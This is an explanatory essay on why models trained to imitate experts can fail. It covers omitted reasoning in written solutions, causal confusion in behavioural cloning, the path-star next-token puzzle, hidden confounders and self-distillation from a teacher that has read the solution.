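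That was the position in June 2026, and questions of this kind are now being settled quickly. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. The result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers and does not by itself settle what threshold circuits can do.

The parity puzzle does not depend on this conjecture, because threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute parity. The transformers that Wies and colleagues trained also learned parity from answers alone for up to 18 bits. So when they failed at 32 bits, it was more likely because training did not find the solution than because the networks could not represent it. A larger network might likewise be able to represent a computation but never learn it from training text that omits the steps.

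### Solutions that are not written in the order of discovery

The learning results above assume that the visible steps are the ones that produced the answer, in the right order. On Xiang and colleagues' account, that holds only for easy problems, such as simplifying the expression above. With q for the question, s₁ to sₙ for the written steps and a for the answer, they describe the easy case as

p(a | q) ∝ ∫ p(a | s₁, …, sₙ, q) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, q) dS

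The product is the probability of a chain of steps, each of which follows from the question and the steps before it. The first factor is the probability of the answer given those steps. The integral adds up the contributions of all the chains that might lead to the answer.

For a hard problem, they propose a different process:

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

Here the z's are the thoughts that never reach the page, such as trying an idea, seeing it fail and trying another. Only after this search does the author write the steps and the answer, and the author composes them as a whole. The probability of the printed solution is then

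p(a, s₁, …, sₙ | q) ∝ ∫ p(a, s₁, …, sₙ | z₁, …, z_K, q) · ∏ₜ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, q) dZ

*Chain of thought* usually means the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. Xiang and colleagues call the hidden sequence of z's a *Meta Chain-of-Thought*, or Meta-CoT. The second formula has the same form as the one for the doctor's notes, but a search that can be recomputed replaces the slide.

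Their main example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on a straight line. It turns clockwise about that point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often.

The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge. It starts by choosing a line with about half the points on each side, and the reason this works becomes clear only later. In any given direction, only one line through a point divides the set that way, so the turning line must eventually pass through every point. Only a few contestants found the solution. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried standard tools, such as the convex hull, that led nowhere. The solution is widely available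 online, but there is little discussion of why those approaches fail.

A model that writes from left to right can in principle produce such a solution, because the rules of probability allow any text to be broken into a series of next-word probabilities, regardless of how its author composed it. But those probabilities can be very hard to calculate. "Choose a line that splits the points in half" is a likely opening only because of what comes later, so a model may have to do much of the search before it can predict the first sentence. This is close to Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that predicting a printed solution without the search can be arbitrarily complex, just as predicting an answer without the steps can be.

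### How well the evidence supports this account

Xiang and colleagues support their account with results from HARP, a set of school competition problems graded by difficulty. Most language models of the time wrote solutions about as long as the human ones at every level. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, matched human length on the easiest problems but wrote far more on the hard ones, where its accuracy advantage was also mostly larger. These results fit the idea that human solutions record the whole reasoning process for easy problems but omit most of it for hard ones.

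Other explanations fit equally well. Rewarding a model for correct answers could train it to check its work and try alternatives on harder problems, however people solved them. HARP also does not record how long people searched before they wrote their solutions. Xiang and colleagues present their interpretation as a hypothesis and accept that the distinction is not clear-cut, since a model may do part of the search internally.

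They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on written mathematics solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 20% to 40% when it gave a single answer to each problem. With four attempts per problem, even the earliest saved version exceeded 40%, and with 64 attempts the final version solved nearly 85%. The 85% figure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so it assumes a perfect checker. The model had evidently learned from finished solutions to produce many correct answers that it could not reliably pick out in one try. Xiang and colleagues call the study preliminary and say the gains might disappear with larger models and more training. The experiment shows that search helps a model trained on polished text, but it provides little evidence about whether the lack of search in that text caused the weakness.

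Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small models from scratch on CountDown, a game in which a player combines four numbers to reach a target, and on hard Sudoku puzzles. For each game, one model learned from complete records of a search program's work, including its dead ends. Another learned from the same records cut down to the path to the solution. When tested, the first model wrote out its search, while the second made many separate attempts and succeeded if any of them was correct. Both had the same computing budget.

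In Sudoku, the model trained on full searches did better, as the Meta-CoT account would suggest. But in CountDown, the model trained only on solutions did better, and it needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the problems it solved. The search-trained model had copied the search program's inefficiencies along with its method. It also wrote out steps that it could have handled internally, and a version trained on records with one step removed did about as well as the solutions-only model.

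The solutions-only model in the CountDown study still searched by making repeated attempts, and answers in these games are trivial to check, so the result doesn't show that search is unnecessary. It does show that a record of a search is only as useful as the search itself. If mathematicians published all their failed attempts, models would learn how to explore, but they would also learn bad ways of exploring. In the same study, after further training by reinforcement learning, the models that had seen full searches discovered better strategies than those in their training data. The solutions-only models became more accurate on their first attempt but gained less from making many attempts.

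## Copying what accompanies an expert's choice instead of what caused it

An imitator that doesn't know an expert's reasons can still predict the expert's choices from anything that reliably accompanies those choices. It may then do very well on recorded data but fail as soon as it has to make the choices itself. Researchers call this *causal confusion*, a term from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019).

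### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues imagine training two models to drive from recordings of a human driver. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and the other on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both learn to predict the driver's actions with little error, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first model learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

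Suppose a driver brakes ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. An imitator that brakes exactly when the light is on will disagree with the driver in two frames per stop. When the driver starts to brake, the light is still off, and when the driver lets go, it is still on. That is 20 frames out of 1,000, so the imitator is right 98% of the time. It will do about as well on new recordings, because a human driver controls the light in those too.

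When the imitator drives, its own actions control the light. The light is off at the start, so the imitator doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes. The 2% of frames the imitator got wrong included every moment when the driver had to start braking.

The light and the braking go together because both depend on the moment before. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is usually still there, so the driver keeps braking. The driver was also braking a moment ago, so the light is on now. What the driver saw and did a moment ago is therefore a confounder. Testing the model on held-out recordings, the usual check, can't reveal the mistake because those recordings contain the same confounder.

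An experimenter could expose this mistake by switching the light on and off by hand, because the driver would ignore the change. In causal notation, the imitator needs to learn p(Aₜ | do(Xₜ)), which describes what the expert would do if someone else had set up the situation. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an imitator can match the expert in all such cases only if it relies on the same variables as the expert.

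### More information, worse driving

They tested this on five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The others were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

In one version of each task, the imitator's input also included the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number, and for the Atari games it was a digit in the corner of the screen. In the other version, the extra number was random and the screen had no digit.

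Every imitator ended up with almost no error on held-out recordings. The imitators that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the digit predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the one without it, but played worse.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the digit is an artificial cue added by the experimenters. The paper studies a more natural version of the problem, in which an imitator infers the expert's last action from a series of past observations and repeats it.

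Results from earlier driving research fit this pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images and also gave some of them the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out actions (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
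| Human interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

A car's recent positions show whether it has been turning or slowing down, and drivers usually keep doing what they were just doing, so the history improved the predictions. But the cars that used it covered about half the distance of those that didn't, and had nearly twice as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because it would have made the held-out predictions worse. But the collision counts vary widely, and the comparison doesn't directly show which cues the imitators relied on.

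### Finding the cause by intervening

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues treated each possible set of causes as a hypothesis to test. In MountainCar, the three input variables are the car's position, its speed and the added previous action. Each may or may not be a cause of the expert's choice, so there are 2³ = 8 hypotheses. They wrote each hypothesis as a list G of ones and zeros, with a one for each variable counted as a cause.

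They trained a single network to act on any of these hypotheses:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X ⊙ G is the input with every variable that G leaves out set to zero. The network received a random G with each training example, so it learned to do as well as it could with any subset of the inputs.

Then they had the network play the task to the end using one hypothesis at a time, and recorded each total score. A hypothesis that relied on the previous action would tend to score badly. With 30 variables there are more than a billion hypotheses, too many to try, so they gave each variable a weight and fitted the weights to the scores. Each attempt then gave some information about many hypotheses. In another version, they asked the expert what to do in the situations where the hypotheses disagreed most.

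In MountainCar and Hopper, letting the imitator act and scoring the results identified the correct causes within tens of attempts and removed most of the damage. For the Atari games, another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself lowered the scores. In Pong and UpNDown, the repaired imitators did as well as imitators that also used compressed screens but never saw the digit. Asking the expert helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

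The method also depends on each input corresponding to a separate thing in the world. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three variables together, so that each input mixed causes with the misleading cue, the scores fell.

Recordings alone would not have been enough to identify the causes. A standard statistical test for a cause checks whether a variable still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, each variable carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action. Given the previous state and action, none added more than 0.03 bits, and the misleading cue added slightly more than either true cause. The test therefore suggested that nothing in the input caused the expert's actions. It fails here because the previous state and action fully determine the car's position and speed, so these can't add any information.

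### When the cause is missing from the record

In these experiments, the imitator's input usually included the true cause, such as the pedestrian in the camera image or the ball on the Pong screen. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the problem in the same way, with an imitator that can observe all the expert's inputs but not which of them caused the expert's actions.

Suppose, by contrast, that the doctor asks patients to come back in six weeks if the slide is clean and in two weeks if it shows fungus, and records the appointment in the notes just before the verdict. The appointment then predicts the verdict perfectly, so an imitator will learn to rely on it. An imitator that has to write the whole record itself will pick one of the two dates without having seen a slide, then write the verdict that matches.

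Masking the dashboard works in the car because the imitator can still see the pedestrian, but if the appointment is masked, the imitator has only the symptoms, which give a 70% chance that there is no fungus. The search over hypotheses wouldn't help either, because the slide isn't one of the variables. When the cause is a fact or thought that was never written down, the imitator has only the cues that accompany it.

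Even when a model could work out the reasoning that a text omits, it may never learn to do so if an easier cue predicts most of the words.

### A puzzle with an easy shortcut

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle in which this happens. It uses a *path-star graph*, a set of numbered points with several separate paths, or arms, leading out from one starting point. The model receives the start, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the links between points, and has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

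Suppose there are two arms, 12→31→7→45 and 12→58→20→3, and the goal is 45. The answer is 12, 31, 7, 45. This is easy to find by working backwards, because only 7 leads to 45, only 31 leads to 7, and only 12 leads to 31. Working forwards, the model has to choose between 31 and 58 at the first step, and nothing about those numbers shows which one leads to 45.

Language models normally train by *teacher forcing*, predicting each token from the correct ones before it. A model can therefore predict the 7 by finding the link that starts with the preceding 31 and copying its other end. This works for every point after the first choice and doesn't require using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

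The copying trick also removes most of what could have taught the model to plan. The full answer lists every point on the route back from the goal, but a model that can copy those points learns nothing more from them. It still has to learn the first choice, which requires tracing the whole route back without writing anything down.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is the same kind of search as the parity puzzle. With five hidden steps and ten candidate operations for each, a model would have 10⁵ combinations to try. They accept that the search could be much shorter in this puzzle, because the same operation works at every step and a model inclined to reuse one operation would have only ten to try.

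The researchers trained three kinds of network on 200,000 examples each, and almost all did no better than picking an arm at random. The table shows the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, got right. Path lengths include the starting point.

| Arms and path length | Ordinary training | First choice only | No correct prefixes | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
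| 2 arms, length 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, length 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, length 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first point, most of the models followed that point's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. A model that received the correct first point almost always completed even paths of length 40, so accumulating errors did not cause the failures.

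In the "no correct prefixes" condition, the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone, which made the copying trick impossible. GPT-2 Large solved three of the five kinds of graph in the table, but small networks trained from scratch almost always failed. GPT-2 Large learned the points nearest the goal first, as it would if it were working backwards. Nearly every model solved the puzzle when it wrote the path backwards, because each step then had only one possible answer.

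As in the brake light example, average accuracy hides the failure. A model that guesses which of two arms to take and copies the rest of a five-point path predicts about 90% of the tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens, but it reaches the goal only half the time.

### The dispute over the cause

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, confirmed the failure but doubted that teacher forcing fully explains it. Small models failed even when they had to predict only the first choice, so the copying trick could not have directly interfered with their learning. Bachmann and Nagarajan had found the same and took it as support for their account, in which the trick leaves the model with only the first choice to learn, and that choice is too hard to learn by itself. Frydenlund asked why it should be so hard when the prompt includes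 the goal.

Whether ordinary teacher forcing succeeds depends partly on how the puzzle presents the graph. When Frydenlund kept the links of each arm together and put the start and goal before the graph, it succeeded in all 11 training runs for each number of arms from two to five. With the links shuffled, it failed in every run.

Overfitting also contributed to the failure. Almost every graph in the training data appeared with only one goal, so a model could connect the answer with accidental features of the graph. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with different goals to teach the model that the answer depends on the goal. An encoder-decoder model, which can read the graph in both directions before it writes, then solved the shuffled puzzle in one of 11 runs when the graph had two arms and in three of 11 when it had three. The model was trained with teacher forcing, so these runs show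 that training on correct prefixes doesn't always prevent a model from learning the first choice.

The most reliable model succeeded in nearly every run with two to five arms. It could read both the graph and the answer in both directions, and it trained by filling in hidden points, so it often couldn't use the copying trick, which makes its success weaker evidence about teacher forcing. Models that read only from left to right, as most language models do, never solved the shuffled puzzle, although Frydenlund proved that such a model can represent a solution.

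Frydenlund concludes that the failure comes from combining teacher forcing with left-to-right reading, and doubts that it extends to tasks that don't involve rebuilding a graph from shuffled links. Bachmann and Nagarajan did find a milder effect in three-digit addition, where a model trained without correct prefixes needed fewer examples to learn than one trained with them. They also suspect, but have not tested, that models trained on finished stories will write arbitrary plot twists. An author may decide early that a traitor is really a double agent, but a model can learn to predict the revelation from the pages before it without learning that the author planned it.

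### Later repairs

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary training method but changed the data. In half of the training examples, they copied a later stretch of the path and inserted it between special markers just before the first choice. A billion-parameter model trained on this data solved graphs with up to 20 arms and paths of length 5, even when it wrote the answer without the inserted stretch. With paths of length 10, it still picked between two arms at random unless it first wrote a later part of the path, which raised its accuracy to as much as 91%.

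They also tried the method on short children's stories. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred their model's stories to an ordinary model's 77% of the time when the researchers specified a later sentence for the story to reach, but only 40% of the time when both models wrote freely. Practice with later sentences helped the model reach a set ending, but there is no sign that it made the model plan better stories of its own.

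Model size also mattered. With ordinary training, the billion-parameter model did no better than guessing on every kind of graph. A model three times as large perfectly solved graphs with two or five arms and paths of length 5, but still did no better than guessing when there were 20 arms or the paths were longer. A larger model can therefore overcome the failure with next-token training, at least on small graphs.

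### Would more text cure causal confusion?

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have debated whether models trained on enough text will stop being causally confused. The case that they won't has two parts.

Written records can omit the cause of an expert's choice. Suppose that 30% of patients with an itchy, scaly patch have a fungus at one clinic, but 60% do at another, which treats a wrestling club. A model trained on equal numbers of records from both would learn that the chance is 45%, which is wrong at both clinics, and more records wouldn't help. The model needs the microscope slide, or at least something in the text that shows which clinic the patient visited.

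*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a blog post, argues that a model trained on static text learns P(X | Y), or which things tend to occur together. To act, a model needs P(X | do(A)), or what happens as a result of its own actions. Those actions can also lead to situations that its training data never covered, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian.

The main reply is that people constantly write about causes, in everyday explanations as well as in scientific papers, and a model has to learn some of this to predict what they will write. It can read that the moon causes the tides and that correlation is not causation. Most people learn science in the same way, without running controlled experiments. A model that has read about imitators and brake lights might avoid the mistake when it drives.

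Defenders of the original argument accept that models will probably learn to discuss causes as people do, but doubt that this knowledge will reliably guide the models' own reasoning. They add that people can also draw on an intuitive understanding of causes.

A network can sometimes infer causes it never sees. The one that Andreas trained worked out the type of author from traces in the text. Gregor Mendel likewise inferred units of heredity he couldn't see, but the defenders answer that he needed breeding experiments, which a model with a fixed set of documents can't run. Andreas's result suggests that experiments aren't always necessary. A model could learn to tell the two clinics apart if their notes differed in style, but it couldn't infer from style what was on a particular patient's slide.

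Some also expect larger models to discard false causes because true ones explain more of the data more simply. This is plausible in the brake light example, where the rule "brake for obstacles" also fits the frames in which "follow the light" fails.

Further training in which a model acts and gets feedback could remove the confusion, or it could replace the old misleading cues with new ones that happen to work in the new setting. The researchers who made the original argument thought the most important open question was which of these would happen.

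### The evidence on scale

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested whether scale helps, starting with a simplified version of the brake-light problem. A network could see whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake had been on in the previous step, and three random numbers. The recorded driver always braked for obstacles and never otherwise. To measure what the network had learned, they compared two cases that set the cues against each other:

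c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

The score is high for a network that relies on the obstacle and low for one that relies on the light. Every network with at least one nonlinear layer came close to the right solution, and deeper networks got there faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although it could have represented the solution.

In this problem, the two cues point to different choices only when an obstacle appears or disappears. Those moments are rare, but a network that keeps reducing its error eventually has to get them right, and it can do that only by using the obstacle. More data and a more capable network can therefore fix the confusion, as long as the true cause is among the inputs.

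Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play video games from recordings of people playing. Each model could see the screen and the player's previous actions, so it could copy those actions and ignore the screen. To measure how much a model used the screen, they replaced about half of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, left the actions alone, and added up how much the model's predictions changed:

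score = Σ KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) )

Here o is the original series of images, õ is the altered one, a is the series of actions, and KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except when there was very little data. It also kept rising during training, even after the model began to overfit.

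This is good evidence that scale reduces one kind of causal confusion, the habit of repeating the last action. But the score shows only that a model depends on the screen, not that it depends on the right part. A model that relied on a brake light on the dashboard could score as highly as one that relied on the road. The improvements in play were also modest. The largest model averaged 36.8 seconds to complete a loop in a simple hovercraft game, compared with 41.1 for the smallest, whose times varied by about nine seconds.

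More data without a larger model may not help. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a small network that learned a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. Its average score stayed flat as its training data grew about 60-fold, although it hit the ball more often. The paper attributes the failure to situations missing from the recordings, such as a peg knocked to the edge of the board, and doesn't claim that causal confusion was responsible. *Causal Machine Learning* cites a closer parallel, in which models that learned from human comparisons what counts as good robot behaviour remained causally confused on three tasks, even with many comparisons.

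*CausalGame* (2026) tested leading language models from the first half of 2026 as agents in survival games with hidden mechanisms. The models mostly failed to identify the mechanisms, and giving them more computation for reasoning didn't consistently help. In one family of games, only two attempts reached the highest level of survival. Both did so by trial and error, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. These results suggest that reading about causes isn't enough to enable a language model to find new ones, but they don't show whether larger models are less confused than smaller ones.

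The favourable results on scale also don't extend to causes that never appear in the data. If the doctor occasionally booked the wrong appointment, an imitator would learn that appointments are slightly unreliable, but it still wouldn't have the slide.

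## How closely an imitator can copy an expert who knows more

An imitator that never sees the slide can at best copy what the doctor does on average. Hossain and colleagues prove this in a few lines.

Let x stand for what the imitator sees, as before, and r for the expert's private information. The expert takes action a with probability q(a | x, r), while the imitator has to use a single distribution, p(a | x), whatever r happens to be. The KL divergence KL(q ‖ p), which measures the mismatch, is the average of log₂(q / p) over the expert's actions. Now let q̄(a | x) be the expert's behaviour averaged over every r that fits x. Since log(q / p) = log(q / q̄) + log(q̄ / p), and the last part doesn't involve r, the average mismatch splits in two:

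E_r[KL(q ‖ p)] = E_r[KL(q ‖ q̄)] + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

The imitator affects only KL(q̄ ‖ p), which is zero when p = q̄. The rest of the mismatch, which remains however long training continues, equals the conditional mutual information I(A; R | X = x). This is how much someone who already knows x can learn about r from the expert's action.

Suppose an expert looks at a fair coin and writes "heads" or "tails" accordingly, and the imitator can't see the coin. The expert's average is half heads and half tails. The expert gives the right word a probability of 1 and the best imitator gives it ½, so the loss is log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit per toss. A coin toss contains only one bit, so the imitator has lost all of it. For the doctor, who finds a clean slide in 70% of patients, the loss per patient is

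0.7 × log₂(1 / 0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1 / 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits

The loss would be about 0.08 bits if only one such patient in 100 had a fungus, and zero if the doctor ignored the slide.

The best copy also depends on how training measures the mismatch. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) compares KL(q ‖ p) with the reverse, KL(p ‖ q), which penalises an imitator for doing things the expert wouldn't. Suppose the doctor prescribes a steroid to 80% of patients with clean slides and an antifungal to 80% of those with a fungus, and refers everyone else to a specialist. Under KL(q ‖ p), the best imitator prescribes steroids to 56% of patients and antifungals to 24%, and refers 20%. Under KL(p ‖ q), it refers everybody, because referral is the only action the doctor ever takes in both cases. That copy would be much safer here, but ordinary next-token training corresponds to KL(q ‖ p).

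### When the missing information doesn't matter

An imitator's prediction loss, measured in bits, doesn't always make its results worse. If the doctor chooses between two equally good creams according to which one is in stock, an imitator that doesn't know the stock can't predict the choice, but its patients do just as well. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when an imitator can be sure of matching an expert's results.

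Their test uses a causal diagram, with arrows from each cause to its effects. They delete every arrow that leads out of the expert's action and then check whether some set of the things the imitator sees blocks all the remaining connections between the action and the outcome. If so, the imitator can match the expert's results by copying how often the expert takes each action, given those things. If not, no method can guarantee a match in every world that fits the diagram.

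One of their examples uses drone footage of a motorway that shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver can see. The light affects both what the driver does and whether that action is right. In a simplified version where every variable is either 0 or 1, the driver always gets it right, while any imitator trained on the footage gets it right half the time.

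If the light still influences the driver but has no direct effect on the outcome, the imitator can do as well as the driver by copying how often the driver speeds up in each traffic situation. Its prediction loss is still a full bit per decision, because it can't predict when the driver will speed up, but this no longer makes its outcomes worse than the driver's. The doctor's case resembles the original version, since the fungus affects both the verdict and whether a steroid will help.

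Failing the test doesn't always rule out imitation. Zhang and colleagues also show that the actual frequencies in the data sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone can't guarantee it.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an example in which an imitator can work out what the expert knew. A human driver reacts to car horns, which a self-driving car without a microphone can't hear. The horns depend on the positions of the surrounding cars, so a car with cameras on all sides can infer when a horn would sound and react as the driver did. In the paper's simplified version, a car without the side cameras can do no better than chance.

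Imitation is harder when the expert makes several decisions in a row. Suppose two hidden coins, U₁ and U₂, each come up 0 or 1. The expert's first action copies U₁. A signal then shows 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert's second action copies the signal. The goal is for the two actions to differ exactly when U₂ is 1, and the expert always achieves it. An imitator can follow the rule for the second action perfectly, but it has to guess U₁, so it succeeds only half the time. The signal doesn't help it choose better, because without U₁ the signal reveals nothing about U₂.

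This case passes an older test for series of actions, so Kumor and colleagues designed a new one. It works backwards from the last action and assumes at each step that the imitator, not the expert, will take the later actions. It also detects cases where a later action makes up for an earlier mistake.

### Working out the hidden facts along the way

Sometimes an imitator can discover the expert's private information while it acts. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) studies tasks in which that information stays the same throughout. In the simplest task, one of five buttons is correct, and the expert knows which one and usually presses it. After each press, a signal indicates whether the button was correct, but it is sometimes wrong. The imitator has to start with a random press, but after enough signals it should be able to identify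 the correct button and do as well as the expert.

An imitator trained by behavioural cloning may never manage this. In all its training data, an expert was pressing the buttons, so each press was strong evidence of which button was correct. Suppose the expert presses the correct button 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is wrong 20% of the time. The imitator presses button 3 and gets a negative signal. The signal divides the odds of button 3 being correct, relative to button 5, by 4, but the press multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.025 = 36. The odds rise ninefold overall, so the imitator will probably press button 3 again. In one such experiment, the cloned imitator kept pressing its first button and was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps.

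If the signal were wrong only 1% of the time, a negative signal would cut the odds of button 3 by a factor of 99. That outweighs the factor of 36, so the imitator would move on. Swamy and colleagues found similar sharp boundaries, where a small change in either error rate determined whether cloning worked. Cloning worked more often when the expert made more mistakes, because the presses were then weaker evidence.

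The solution is for the imitator to treat only the signals as evidence, not its own presses. It can learn to do this by training on its own attempts, for example with an expert who shows what they would have done at each point. Swamy and colleagues prove that such an imitator's average performance approaches the expert's over time if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes can be corrected. They also prove that, on some tasks, a cloned imitator's early mistakes can keep hurting its performance.

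Another test used simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. In one task, only the expert saw the target, and the imitator saw whether it was running too fast or too slowly. An imitator trained only on the expert's recorded actions did worse on average when it could also see the last five time steps, although those steps contained useful clues. An imitator trained on its own attempts, with corrections from the expert, showed no such sharp decline.

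A model imitating a doctor could in principle learn from the patient's history. If a rash gets worse after weeks of steroid cream, a fungus becomes more likely. But by then the patient has had weeks of the wrong treatment, and a model trained only on old notes never gets to practise. History also helps less when the information only the expert has keeps changing and leaves only brief traces.

Some confounders are hidden from the expert too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the records omit. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final prices, but staff don't know these costs when they set the margins. An imitator should therefore try to infer the seasons and events while ignoring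 the cost fluctuations, though both appear in the records only as unexplained changes in price.

The best imitator is again an average. It takes the action the staff intended, averaged over whatever the history h leaves open about the season. Cloning learns something else:

E[action | h] = E[intended action | h] + E[noise | h]

The noise term isn't zero, because recent costs have also left their mark on the history. Shao and colleagues remove it by using only older history, from before the current cost fluctuations began, to separate the staff's intentions from the noise. They prove that over T steps the imitator's score falls short of the expert's by at most

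T² (cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the error in fitting the imitator, ν grows as the older history becomes less informative, and c reflects how strongly the noise disturbs the task. δ measures how much of what the expert saw cannot be inferred from the history. Better fitting reduces ε but not δ.

In a simulation of ticket pricing, cloning with or without the history did about as badly as random pricing, and the new method came closest to the expert. But when the noise lasted 20 steps, the new method did little better than one that ignored the seasons. It also assumes that the noise adds to the expert's action and fades within a known number of steps, which users generally can't verify. Shao and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit every setting, and that the assumption about how the noise acts often fails in healthcare.

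### A model taught by a copy that has read the solution

Robotics researchers often give a teacher *privileged information*, which the student won't have when it is deployed. In one project, a driving program with only a camera learned from another program that received the exact layout of each scene. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, explain that this worked because the student could recover the layout from the image. They contrast it with a result by Luca Weihs and colleagues, who showed that a student can end up with a provably poor strategy when its teacher acts on information the student can't recover. Weihs and colleagues called this shortfall the *imitation gap*.

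The same problem now arises for language models in a training method called *on-policy self-distillation*. A model, the student, attempts a maths problem. The teacher is a copy of the same model that has also read a worked solution. It reads the student's attempt and, at every point, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means the student learns from its own attempts, not from text that someone else wrote. The method provides feedback on every token without needing a larger model, whereas the usual kind of reinforcement learning gives a single reward at the end.

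A worked solution isn't strictly private, because a capable enough student could derive it from the problem. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and apply their averaging result only to the parts of the solution that the student can't work out.

To find out how much the solution helps, they cut off a student's attempts at various points and let the model continue them, with or without extra information. The table shows how often the continuation reached the correct answer, for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

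| Extra information | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Correct attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Correct attempts, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 77% | 99% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 91% | 37% | 93% |
| None | 37% | 95% | 50% | 97% |

The solution made a large difference only on attempts that had originally failed. An unrelated solution didn't help, so the teacher's advantage came from the solution's content, which the student lacks. About 72% of the smaller model's training attempts never reached a correct answer, mostly because they ran out of space, so most of the training was on attempts where the teacher depended on the solution.

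Self-distillation raised the average score on three maths competitions by 3.05 points for the 1.7B model, 1.98 for the 4B model and 0.14 for an 8B model. Larger models may gain less because the solution helps them less, rather than because the imitation gap hurts them more. On failed attempts, the solution added 40 percentage points for the 1.7B model and only 17 for the 4B model.

The trend is also uncertain. The 4B and 8B results come from single training runs. With a larger training budget, the same method scored 64.80 at 8B, about 2.2 points above the original model. Training caps how much any one token can contribute to the mismatch, and Hossain and colleagues show that the cap can reverse the direction of some updates, so the averaging result doesn't describe the method exactly.

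### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues construct a case in which a student learns nothing from a teacher that never fails. The task is to write a string of T identical bits. The student picks each bit by tossing a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability 2 / 2ᵀ, or about 1 in 500 for ten bits. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt and recommends the attempt's final bit at every position. A teacher that wrote its own string by this rule would succeed every time.

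Suppose the student writes 0110 on one attempt and 0111 on another. After 011, the teacher recommends a 0 in the first case and a 1 in the second. The student can't tell the two cases apart, because it hasn't tossed the coin for the final bit yet. The same is true at every position, so the recommendations average 50% zeros and 50% ones, which is what the student was already writing.

Training changes nothing here because KL(q̄ ‖ p), the part of the average mismatch that training can remove, is already zero when p is the current student. The teacher and the student still differ by a full bit at every position, but that whole difference comes from the teacher's private information.

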